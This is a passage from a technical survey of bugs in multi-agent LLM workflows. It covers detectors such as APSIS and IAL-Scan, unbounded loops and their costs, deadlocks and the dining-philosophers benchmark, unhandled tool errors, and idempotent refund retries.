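### What the labels add, and how other tools did

APSIS found 50% of the faulty workflows using only connections and types. Adding the labels and merge rules raised this to 84%, or 46 more bugs. The gain was largest for starved steps, endless loops and shared state, which makes sense because these faults depend on mandatory inputs and merge rules.

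The 50% is puzzling, though, because Chen and colleagues say that only about a quarter of workflow bugs are visible without the labels. The benchmark may contain an unusually large share of these visible bugs. Or some alarms may have pointed to something other than the known bug, since the scoring gave credit to whichever detector fired.

The frameworks' own validators passed all 135 faulty workflows. This shows that APSIS finds faults the validators miss, but the validators can still be useful. Microsoft lists checks for incompatible message types, unreachable steps and invalid connections in its Agent Framework, and a developer who gets such an error will usually fix the mistake without filing a report. The bugs in an issue tracker are therefore mostly those that got past the validator, so a score near zero was to be expected.

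A validator can also miss errors that it is documented to catch. LangChain says that compiling a LangGraph workflow checks for orphaned steps, but Chen and colleagues give an example in which a workflow containing a step with no connections compiles without an error or warning.

CodeQL, a general tool for searching code for faults, found 7% of the faulty workflows. Workflow code creates a graph through ordinary function calls, and CodeQL has no built-in way to represent that graph. After Chen and colleagues extended it to read the graph, it found 17%.

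Language models did much better on recall. The researchers gave each workflow's source code, without comments, to three models and asked about six areas in which faults occur:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall if the category must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% | 44% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% | not reported |

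The form of the question probably contributed to the false alarms. Each model had to answer yes or no for all six areas, and a single mistaken yes was presumably enough to flag a sound workflow. If a model made this mistake on one question in eight, independently, it would flag 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55%, of the sound workflows. Asking the model to defend each alarm in a second prompt might have removed many of them. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller. Still, a deterministic analyzer that takes 0.7 seconds per workflow is easier to run on every code change than a model.

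### New bugs in real projects

The best evidence for APSIS comes from projects outside the benchmark. Chen and colleagues applied it to more than 40 actively maintained open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories. Maintainers have fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three.

At least 16 of the 36 faults concern shared state, and some could expose one customer's data to another. The hindsight project connected its tools to a memory store when the workflow was built, so different customers shared the store. In OctoBot, concurrent runs stored their identifiers in the same slot, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. Neither fault would show up in a test with a single user.

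These results show that APSIS can find bugs its authors hadn't already studied. However, the paper doesn't report how many other alarms APSIS raised in these projects or how many were false, so APSIS's precision on real code is unknown.

### How precision depends on the share of faulty workflows

The earlier estimate of APSIS's precision for one faulty workflow in ten extends to any other share. If p is the share of faulty workflows, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

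precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The table uses r = 0.84 and f = 0.08 for APSIS, and r = 0.80 and f = 0.54 for GPT-5.5.

| Share of faulty workflows | Precision of APSIS | Precision of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If one workflow in ten had a fault, a developer would examine about two APSIS alarms for each real fault. That seems acceptable, because each alarm names a step or slot to look at. With GPT-5.5, the developer would examine about seven, and many developers would stop reading them. APSIS is weakest on routing faults, where its false-positive rate was 20%. If one workflow in ten had a routing fault, only about a third of the alarms would be correct.

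Nobody has measured what share of workflows have these faults. APSIS found confirmed bugs in roughly half of the projects it examined, so the faults may be fairly common, but a project can contain many workflows and these projects were not a random sample.

The false-positive rate may change too. The benchmark's sound cases are repaired workflows that closely resemble faulty ones, so they may be harder than average, and the rate could be lower on other code. But large applications probably contain more edges that the translator can't resolve, and APSIS treats those as unsafe, which would raise the rate. A team could measure the rate for its own code by running the analyzer on a few dozen workflows and counting the false alarms.

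### What a recording shows that code does not

Static analysis can establish that two agents may interfere with each other. A recording of an actual run can show whether they did. Khan's concurrency study defines a fault called stale generation, in which one agent reads a value, a second agent changes it while the first is still producing its output, and the first then commits a result based on the old value. For a slot that agent A reads and agent B writes, the condition is

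A's read time < B's write time < A's write time

and the value that A read must differ from the one that B wrote. In the shop, this could happen if an agent drafts a delivery confirmation while the customer is changing the address. A model may take seconds or minutes to respond, so there is plenty of time for such a change.

The definition requires times and values, which the code does not contain, but the code can still show where the fault is possible. Khan examined 16 common multi-agent designs and found six in which one agent can read a slot while another writes to it. He then ran all 16 with the steps forced to overlap. The six produced stale generations in all 20 runs with each of three models, and the other ten produced none. Static analysis thus predicted where this fault could occur, but the experiment did not measure how often it occurs when nobody forces the overlap.

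Stale generations appear to be rare in existing recordings. MAST is a public collection of 1,242 runs from seven multi-agent systems. Khan converted 600 of these runs into a suitable format and found no stale generations. Few of the converted runs had the kind of shared state that the fault requires, so we can infer little from this about LangGraph workflows that do.

Recordings also make it possible to test whether a conflict mattered. Khan took conflicts from recorded runs and asked the agents to decide again with the up-to-date value:

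- A reviewer, who had to assess a shared document, reached a different decision in all 43 cases.
- An engineer, who could also rely on the original support ticket, did so in 18 of 33.
- An editor, who wrote text that didn't depend on the value, never did in 100 cases.

The reviewer and editor worked in the same workflow, so only 43 of its 143 conflicts (30%) changed anything. A static rule would treat all 143 alike. *CoAgent* (2026) similarly observes that when agents read widely, one agent can add a line to a log file that another has scanned, and the second agent's plan usually remains valid. *CoAgent* proposes letting the language model judge which conflicts are real, which is reasonable while the agent is running because the model has information about what its plan depends on.

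A recording can be misleading if it leaves out the relevant events. LangGraph's standard tool-running component can carry out tool calls in the wrong order (Section 2). Khan demonstrated this with five tools that had to run in sequence, from creating a database to switching on live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several tools at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the calls took effect out of order. In some cases live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. The delays were simulated, but the component and the model's requests were real.

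The conversation log listed the results in the intended order every time, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the fault. The framework's code does show that it starts the calls in parallel. Whether this causes harm depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one tool at a time and never triggered the fault.

Logs of what agents read have gaps as well. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes software that records each agent's requests for shared data and rejects a result if that data has since changed. In one workload, the log captured only 26.1% of the references to shared data within a single step. Keeping the log for a whole session covered far more of them, but coverage was measured against the agents' own reports of what they had used, which were often exaggerated.

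Some failures don't obviously match any of APSIS's twelve detectors. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) searches logs of how programming agents coordinate for edits that overwrite another agent's work, agents that repeatedly fail to obtain a lock, and agents that redo a finished task. Locks alone did not prevent the repeated work, because a lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time but doesn't record that the task is done. The missing record is a gap in the scaffolding, and once logs have revealed it, a developer could write a static rule to look for it in other workflows.

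## Runs that never finish: unbounded loops and deadlocks

Wiring faults usually crash a run or spoil its result. Other faults keep a run from ending, and developers can miss them because nothing crashes. In *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), published by the cloud software foundation CNCF, practitioners describe agents in production that loop, call the same tool repeatedly and run up unusual costs. Ordinary monitoring, which tracks whether a service is up and how fast it responds, does not show why this happens.

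Four conditions can look alike from outside. The shop's email agent could run into any of them:

- In a legitimate long loop, the agent works through 3,000 old emails. The list gets shorter each time, and the loop ends when the list is empty.
- In an unbounded loop, a reviewing model sends a draft back until it is satisfied, and nothing else can end the exchange. It may take one round or go on forever.
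- In a livelock, the complaints agent passes a message to the refunds agent, which decides that it is a complaint and passes it back. Both agents keep working, but the customer gets no answer.
- In a deadlock, the refunds agent has locked the order record and needs the customer record, while the address agent has locked the customer record and needs the order record. Neither can continue.

An unbounded loop is a fault in the code that may do no harm for months. A livelock occurs in a particular run, and it usually lasts only because the loop behind it has no bound. *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that operators overlook livelocks because one agent's count of transferred requests and the other's count of received tasks rise together, so both dashboards look healthy. A deadlock costs little because the waiting agents make no model calls, but the work stops.

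### Exits and bounds

An exit is a route out of a loop. A bound is a fixed limit that ends the loop whatever the model outputs. This version of the shop's review loop has an exit and two limits, and it can still run forever:

```python
while True:
    draft = run_agent(writer, message, max_turns=10)
    verdict = run_agent(reviewer, draft, max_turns=10)
    if verdict == "approved":
        break
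```

The loop reaches its `break` only if the reviewing model approves. Each `max_turns` limits one call to one agent, and the count restarts with the next call. One round therefore takes at most 20 turns, but nothing limits the number of rounds. Replacing `while True` with `for attempt in range(3)` limits the whole loop to 60 turns. Nested limits multiply, so if other code runs the entire job up to five times, the maximum rises to 300.

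Agentproof's reverse-reachability check tests only whether an exit exists. The rule for runaway loops in Chen and colleagues' APSIS also requires a valid exit, and what counts as valid depends on the framework. A visual workflow builder must have a dedicated loop step, but in frameworks where steps fire as data arrives, an edge that leaves the cycle can be enough. The review loop above could pass such a check.

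Even when a developer has written a limit, it may not work. In the open-source project DATAGEN, APSIS found a loop that could repeat without limit because its step-count guard was unreachable. In another project, the code reset a sub-agent's failure counter each time it wrapped the sub-agent again, so the counter never reached its cap. In cases like these, searching the code for a variable called `max_steps` would have wrongly suggested that a working limit was in place.

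### How IAL-Scan tests for a bound

*When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, an analyzer for what the paper calls infinite agentic loops. These are loops that can repeat costly actions, or keep enlarging the agent's stored data, without an effective bound. It covers Python projects built with eight frameworks and works in five steps:

1. **Collect facts.** IAL-Scan parses the code and records where the agent calls models and tools, what controls repetition, which data grows, and which exits and limits exist. Frameworks hide some of this, so IAL-Scan has a model of each one. It knows, for example, that a handoff in OpenAI's Agents SDK starts another agent and that `max_turns` limits a particular run.
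2. **Build a dependence graph.** Its nodes are the facts that matter for repetition, such as model calls and loop conditions. Its edges are the ways in which one can lead to another, including ordinary calls, workflow moves, tool calls and retries after an error.
3. **Search for cycles.** IAL-Scan looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It keeps a group if the agent can enter it and if it contains agent actions, costly calls or growing data. It drops harmless repetition, such as code that pages through search results.
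4. **Test the bounds.** For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what decides whether the loop continues: a fixed condition, the model, a tool, an outside system, an error or a mixture. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. A framework's default limit counts if it applies to that path.
5. **Prune the alarms.** A language model reads the relevant code for doubtful cases and may suggest discarding an alarm. IAL-Scan accepts the suggestion only if the code supports it and no static fact contradicts it.

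The open-source project bisheng shows why the fourth step has to distinguish exits from bounds. Its code for the Moonshot model service loops as long as the model's reply ends with a tool call. Each round adds the reply and the tool's result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. A `break` in the code exits only an inner loop over the tools. IAL-Scan records an exit that depends on the model, finds no limit on calls or time, and reports the cycle.

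In the paper's example of incomplete coverage, as in the shop's review loop, a turn limit applies to an inner agent but not to the outer loop, in which an evaluator keeps sending the work back.

Retries are another common cause. LiteRAG, an open-source project, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it gets an acceptable one. Reduced to a single loop, the code works like this:

```python
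success = False
while not success:
    try:
        plan = parse(llm.invoke(prompt))
        success = acceptable(plan)
    except ParseError:
        pass
```

If the model's output is malformed, the code ignores the error and calls the model again. If the plan is well-formed but unacceptable, `success` stays false and the code also calls the model again. A model that makes the same formatting mistake every time will keep this loop running until someone stops the program. The usual fix is to limit the number of attempts and fail in a defined way when the limit is reached.

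A limit may not count every kind of repetition. In NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant, when the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and tries again, inside a `while True` loop. LangGraph's recursion limit would not count these retries, because it counts rounds of the graph and the loop runs within one workflow step.

### What IAL-Scan found

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent repositories with 33 million lines of Python. It reported 74 loops, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. They fall into six patterns:

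| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls that repeat without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chats between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 confirmed loops. Both let developers create cycles through framework calls, with no visible loop in the code. When the researchers switched off IAL-Scan's framework models, the tool raised 276 alarms instead of 74 but found only 61 of the 68 loops.

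All six false alarms involved real cycles whose limits were hard to find. For instance, one workflow relied on a framework's default of three iterations, and others kept a counter outside the loop. A developer can probably dismiss such an alarm quickly by pointing to the limit.

The 92% precision depends heavily on the language model. The static steps alone produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. According to the paper, 272 of these were false, so the precision was only 20%. GPT-5.5 cut the 340 candidates to 74.

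It is less certain that all 272 were false. The paper describes human review of the 74 reported loops but not of the 266 candidates that the model discarded. The model was also inconsistent. In two repeat runs, the static steps produced the same 340 candidates, but the final reports contained only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. The totals imply that these runs also kept at least three and four candidates that the original run had discarded, and some of those may be real.

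A team checking its own agent may not need the pruning step. The 340 candidates average about 1.3 per affected project, and most projects had none. The static steps take 3.8 seconds per project and always give the same result. A developer can read one or two candidates, which avoids the risk that the language model discards a real loop.

The researchers also tried a general coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, on the 264 projects. It raised 140 alarms and found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops. It used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan, and in 75 projects it failed or reached the three-minute time limit. GPT-5.5 found only 23 of the 68 loops when it read the files one at a time.

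This comparison favors IAL-Scan, because IAL-Scan had already found all 68 loops on the list and so was certain to get a perfect score. A newer model given more than three minutes might do considerably better than Codex did here.

### Loops that nobody has counted

The 47 projects with confirmed loops make up 0.7% of the sample, but this is a minimum. To look for missed cases, the researchers examined 239 places that only the language models had flagged, and found seven more real loops. IAL-Scan had found 91% of the 75 loops now known in these projects.

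IAL-Scan's true recall could be much lower, because the language models searched only the 264 projects in which it had already found a candidate, and no second method searched the other 6,285. Those are the projects where IAL-Scan is most likely to have missed everything, for example because a developer wrote a custom scheduler that it can't interpret. IAL-Scan also doesn't cover agents in other languages or frameworks, and Rombaut compared programming agents and found that most use a plain loop with no compiled graph.

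We also don't know how many of the 68 loops have ever failed to stop. The reviewers confirmed by reading code that the loops lack protection against running forever, but a model may still exit the loop every time.

Some runs fail to progress even though every loop has a bound. If the shop's writer and reviewer disagree for three rounds and reach the limit, the loop stops as intended, but the customer still has no reply. IAL-Scan excludes such cases unless the cause is visible in the code.

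### What a loop costs

Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a research workflow in LangGraph. One agent analyzes the findings and another verifies them, and the only edge out of the verifying step leads back to the analyzing step:

```
research ---> analyze ---> verify
                 ^            |
                 +------------+
```

This cycle has no exit, so APSIS can detect it from the graph. Adding an edge from `verify` to the end, taken when verification passes, would create an exit but wouldn't limit how many times the cycle can repeat.

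Suppose each turn costs a cents for new text, plus b cents for each earlier turn that the model has to read again. The total cost of N turns is

C(N) = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of N, so a long conversation costs far more than you would expect from the price of a single turn. The table assumes a = 1, b = 0.1 and ten seconds per turn.

| Turns | Time | Cost if each turn starts afresh | Cost if the conversation grows |
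|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 100 | 17 minutes | $1.00 | $5.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | $10.00 | $509.50 |

The growth stops when the conversation fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. After that, the call fails or the code drops older messages. A limit of three rounds, or six turns, would keep the cost under eight cents.

Chen and colleagues describe this run as endless, but LangGraph's recursion limit would probably end it with an error. The developer would lose the result but would not face a huge bill. The danger is greater if someone has raised the limit to allow long tasks, or if the agents exchange messages outside the graph.

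Chen and colleagues link their example to a widely repeated story about a loop that cost $47,000, but the evidence for the story is weak. They cite Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*. Anhaia did not witness the incident and traces it to a Medium post and a Tech Startups article. The original account came from GetOnStack, a company developing a product to prevent such failures. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes that account but warns that it is promotional and that its claims about the product lack independent verification.

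The reported figures are also inconsistent. The loop supposedly ran for 11 days, but the weekly costs cover four weeks, rising from $127 to $891, $6,240 and $18,400. They total $25,658, a little over half of the headline figure.

A bill of $47,000 is at least possible. Over 11 days, it averages $178 an hour, or about 49 cents per turn if each turn takes ten seconds. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Anhaia lists for one model, the model would have to read about 165,000 tokens on every turn. An agent that resends a very long conversation could do that. The story reasonably illustrates the risk, but it shouldn't count as a measured loss, and its many retellings add no evidence.

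Anhaia recommends three guards: a cap on steps, a budget in dollars, and a detector that stops the run when the agent repeats a tool call with identical inputs. The cap and the budget bound the run, though it can exceed the budget by the price of one call if the code checks spending after each call. The detector doesn't guarantee that a loop will end, because it compares hashes, short codes computed from the exact inputs, and misses a repeated call if even one word changes. Anhaia writes that it would have caught the $47,000 loop on its second iteration, but he describes the repeated requests only as "effectively the same", so their inputs may not have been identical.

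### The reports on Devin

Chen and colleagues also cite Devin, a programming agent from Cognition. They say Devin had no stopping rule, so it kept looping for more than a day and used up its budgets. The original report, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025), does not support all of this.

The three testers gave Devin 20 tasks, of which 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. In one of the inconclusive tasks, they asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't allow. Devin spent over a day trying different approaches and making up features. Their report doesn't mention a missing halting condition or an exhausted budget. In another task, Devin got stuck trying to extract data from web pages and then "went to sleep", so that run did end.

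tuliren.vercel.app's *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) describes similar behavior. Devin might write a test that relied on many simulated components and then work far too hard to get all of them running. The author's solution was to give it smaller pieces that were easier to test.

These accounts describe an early product that kept trying new approaches without making progress. Reading the scaffolding could have revealed whether Devin had a limit on time or cost, though not that Railway lacks a feature, but outsiders can't inspect the code. Such a limit would stop hopeless runs but could also stop long ones that are going well. Pausing to let a person decide whether to continue may work better than stopping automatically.

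### Circular waits and fixed ordering

A deadlock over shared resources requires four conditions at once:

- Only one agent can use a resource at a time.
- Agents keep what they hold while they wait for more.
- Nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it.
- The agents wait in a circle, each for something that the next one holds.

Removing any one of them prevents the deadlock. To see whether a circle exists, one can draw a wait-for graph, with an edge from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. In the shop, the refunds agent waits for the address agent, which waits for the refunds agent:

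```
refunds agent  --- needs customer record --->  address agent
refunds agent  <--- needs order record ------  address agent
```

If each resource is a single item, a cycle in this graph means deadlock.

The simplest way to prevent these deadlocks is to make agents request records in a fixed sequence. The shop's developer could number the order record 1 and the customer record 2, and allow agents to request only records with a higher number than any they already hold. If agents were waiting in a circle, each would hold a record with a lower number than the one it was waiting for. Following the circle would then give r₁ < r₂ < … < r₁, which is impossible. This proof makes no assumptions about the model, provided that the code enforces the sequence.

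A static analyzer can look for possible deadlocks by building a graph of the records, with an edge from record A to record B wherever the code may request B while holding A. If the graph has no cycle, the agents cannot form a circular wait over these records. A cycle indicates only a possible deadlock, since the steps involved may never run at the same time.

In a free loop, the model chooses the order of the tool calls. If a tool can lock a record and return without releasing it, the analyzer has to assume that the model may lock records in any order, and it will report a cycle. The developer can avoid this by having each tool lock all the records it needs in the fixed order and release them before returning. No agent then holds a lock while its model is choosing the next call.

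A time limit on waiting also breaks a deadlock, but it can create a livelock. If both agents give up after 30 seconds, release their records and immediately try again, they may deadlock again. They also need a limit on attempts and preferably a random delay before each retry.

### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models avoid circular waits when the code does not prevent them. It used Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. On each turn, it can take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. If all five take their left forks, nobody can eat.

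Each run lasted up to 30 time steps, and the researchers did 20 or 30 runs per condition. The table covers the runs in which agents could not send messages, and shows the share that ended in what the researchers counted as deadlock.

| Agent | All act at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
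| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, random choices led to fewer deadlocks than the choices of any model. Identical agents that reason alike tend to reach for the same side at the same moment. But the samples are small, and GPT-5.2's result is statistically compatible with chance.

The researchers then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often:

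| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Instructions without a goal | 100% |
| A memory of the last five time steps | 90% |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% |
| Instructions to predict what the neighbors will do | 5% |
| Instructions to wait a turn or two at times before taking a fork | 0% |
| Instructions with a fixed order for taking forks | 0% |
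| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

Under the fixed order, even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents take the left. Neighbors 0 and 1 therefore both reach first for the fork between them, and the one that fails to get it waits without holding anything, which prevents a circular wait. This rule also produced the most meals, about five times as many as the unchanged version. Three rounds of messages also worked, but required four to five times as many model calls.

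Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The order was also only an instruction in the prompt. Gemini followed it well enough here, but the proof holds only if the code refuses out-of-order requests.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment shows that changing the rules around a weak model can remove most of its deadlocks. Their conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome goes too far. Under the same protocol, the models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%, and the researchers tested most of the changes on Gemini alone.

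The benchmark also counts a deadlock whenever all forks are taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could release its fork on the next turn. Some of these runs might have recovered.

### Agents that choose to wait

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 also stalled when the agents took turns, which should be easier. Hasan and BusiReddyGari examined the logs and found no circular wait. In the deadlocked runs, Claude's agents chose to wait in about 36% of their actions, compared with 11% for Gemini's in runs without deadlock. Most of Claude's other actions were failed attempts to take a fork. No agent obtained two forks or released one, so the runs reached the time limit. Grok showed a milder form of the same pattern.

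The researchers still counted these runs as deadlocks. The zeros for the other models don't mean that every agent ate. The reported averages imply that Gemini's five agents ate fewer than two meals in total per run.

This finding covers two models, both about a year old, in one setting, so it doesn't show that agents in general stall this way. It does show a limit of static analysis. The locks and blocking calls that cause a circular wait are in the code, but a model's decision to wait is in its output. The code shows only that waiting is permitted. An analyzer that treats every permitted action as possible must assume that any agent with a wait action could choose it forever, so it would have to flag all such agents, including those that never stall.

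An analyzer can still check whether the scaffolding limits the number of consecutive waits or the total time. The time limit must be able to interrupt a call in progress, because if the code checks the clock only between steps, a model call that never returns will keep the check from running.

Writing the waits into an explicit plan makes more of them visible. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents in video games. One model call writes a list of actions for every agent, including steps such as "wait until this teammate reaches that point". While the agents play, the software builds a wait-for graph at every frame and searches it for cycles. If it finds one, it asks the model for a new plan.

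This detects deadlocks during the run, when the software can track which agents are actually waiting for each other. But the plan is complete before the agents start, so a program could check some of it earlier. If agent A must wait for B to open a door before fetching a key, and B must wait for the key before opening the door, a graph of the planned steps already contains the cycle. A new plan could contain another deadlock, so the number of new plans also needs a limit.

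SyncPlan's agents can also wait for a condition in the game, such as an enemy coming into view. If the enemy never appears, the agent waits forever, and a search for cycles won't find the problem because the agent isn't waiting for another agent. The same can happen to the shop's agent when it waits for a payment service that has stopped responding. A time limit will end the wait, but the scaffolding must specify what the agent does next.

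## Tool errors that nothing handles

A tool error is unhandled when a tool call fails, or may have failed, and the scaffolding provides no correct next step. Code can catch an error without handling it. For example, if an order lookup fails and the code continues with an empty record, the program won't crash, but the agent may send the customer a reply about an order it never saw.

Many of these errors begin as an exception, a signal that interrupts a program when an operation fails. A handler is code that catches this signal and decides what to do. Unhandled tool errors take five forms, and static analysis is much better at finding some than others:

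| Form | In the shop | What the code shows |
|---|---|---|
| An exception ends the run | The order lookup fails, the program stops and the customer gets no reply | The missing handler, if the analyzer knows which exceptions the tool can raise |
| Code catches the exception and discards it | Sending fails, but the code marks the message as answered | The handler and what it leaves out |
| The error reaches the model as ordinary text | The model reads "order not found" and has to decide what to do | That the text goes to the model, but not how the model will respond |
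| A timeout leaves the outcome unknown | The payment service doesn't answer, and the refund may or may not have gone through | Whether a second attempt would be safe, but not what happened to the first |
| A tool reports success for an action that failed | The mail service answers "ok" but drops the message | The fault, if the agent's own code writes the message; nothing, if the remote service does |

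### Following an error through the code

To find a missing handler, an analyzer starts inside a tool and lists the exceptions its code can raise. For each one, it moves outward through the functions that call the tool, looking for a handler for that type. If it reaches the top of the program without finding one, the chain of calls is the witness path.

This is hard in Python because functions don't declare which exceptions they may raise. The handler also has to match the exception's type. For example, a handler for Python's built-in `TimeoutError` does not catch the `requests` library's timeout exception.

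Frameworks may also catch exceptions in code the developer doesn't see. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes two setups in which a thin layer of code turns every tool exception into a message for the model. An analyzer that doesn't account for such a layer will report crashes that can't happen.

Ordinary code checkers already flag the plainest form of discarded exception, `except Exception: pass`. Other forms are harder to find. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system in which a function that summarized safety checks counted only those with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the summary reported that all was well. In the same system, 67 checks ran an empty program for months because their code was in a field with a different name. A search for empty handlers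 would find neither fault, but an analyzer could find the first by comparing the statuses that the checks can produce with those that the summary counts.

An error can also lose detail as it passes through layers of code. In one incident in that system, a model provider explained in its response that the free quota had run out. Each layer passed on less of this explanation, until only an error code and a generic reason remained. An analyzer can check whether each handler includes the original error in what it passes on.

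In a workflow graph, the matching check is whether every tool step has a failure edge, meaning a route the workflow takes if the tool fails. That route should lead to a step that can still reach the end. None of Agentproof's five checks or APSIS's twelve detectors covers this, although both tools have most of the information needed. In a free loop, the check is of little use because every error goes back to the model.

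The closest existing tool is Agentable, which Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents*. It uses a graph of the program to find where the agent runs its tools, extracts the surrounding code, and asks a language model (GPT-4o-mini) whether the inputs and outputs have the necessary fault tolerance. A second check looks for tool functions that return nothing or are otherwise defective. The researchers ran Agentable on 84 open-source Python projects, reviewed a sample of its reports, and also tested it on faults that they had planted:

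| Check | Reports | Correct in the sample | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fault tolerance around a tool call | 21 | 16 of 17 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or faulty tool result | 140 | 46 of 57 | 10 of 13 |

These numbers are encouraging but small. Agentable checks for constructs such as `try` and `except`, so a handler that discards the error may well pass. It covers only single agents in Python. No published static tool appears to detect missing failure edges or actions that are unsafe to repeat.

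### A refund that times out

Suppose the shop owes a customer $20 on a $60 order. The refund tool waits ten seconds for the payment service and tries up to three times:

```python
def issue_refund(charge, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.refund(charge, amount, timeout=10)
        except Timeout:
            continue
```

The customer could still receive $60, even though the loop has a bound and the handler catches the right exception. Payment services normally refuse to refund more than the original charge, but three refunds of $20 stay within that limit. The function also returns nothing after three timeouts, and the model may mistake this for success.

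When the first attempt times out, the agent can't tell which of three things has happened. The table shows how many refunds the customer gets if the second attempt succeeds:

| What happened to the first request | Retry at once | Look for the refund, then retry if it is missing | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The refund went through, but the reply got lost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
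| The service is still working on it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Checking for the refund before retrying fails in the last row because the refund hasn't gone through yet. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking can fix this. Suppose an agent always resends a request within T seconds if its checks find no refund. If the original request takes longer than T, every check before then gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and both requests go through. Waiting avoids this only if the agent knows the longest time a request can take, and few services publish that limit.

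The last column uses an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. If the payment service sees the same key twice, it returns the first result instead of paying again. Actions that have the same effect however often they run, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed", don't need a key. The corrected tool looks like this:

```python
def issue_refund(charge, amount, refund_id):
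    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.refund(charge, amount,
                                   key=refund_id, timeout=10)
        except Timeout:
            continue
    raise OutcomeUnknown(refund_id)
```

An analyzer could check for this in four steps:

1. List the tools that change something outside the agent.
2. Find every place where such a call can repeat, including automatic retries in the framework or the payment library.
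3. For each one, require either an action that is harmless to repeat or a key.
4. Trace the key back to its origin, and confirm that all attempts share it and that it survives a restart.

The last step matters because a key is easy to get wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the rounded time. If the code recomputes the key for each attempt and rounds the time down to the hour, a refund sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:00 gets two different keys. Two genuine $20 refunds on the same order in the same clock hour would get the same key, and the customer would receive only one. An identifier that the code stores when it first decides to pay avoids both problems.

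The code should also supply the key itself, because models don't always handle keys correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family chose correctly every time.

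A key prevents a double payment, but it doesn't show whether the customer was paid at all. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed a test system at chosen moments and then replayed the interrupted action. Three simpler versions each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, and the full version never did. A version that had keys and a log of actions but didn't check with the target system also produced no duplicates, but it left the outcome unresolved in all 100 crashes that came just after the action. The exception `OutcomeUnknown` therefore needs its own handler, which queries the payment service about that refund later or hands the case to a person. This protection slows the system, and Xu's full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one.

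### How often agents repeat an action

Li measured this in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The experiment placed faults at chosen calls and compared the agent's actions with a record of what had really taken effect. In the original design, few of the services accepted keys. In a second version, every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted one. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate, pooled over four models:

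| Fault | Few services accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The action was still in progress at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch succeeded before the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents' only instruction to use the keys was a line in each tool's description, but they attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key. These rates cover only runs in which a fault occurred, so they don't measure how often services fail.

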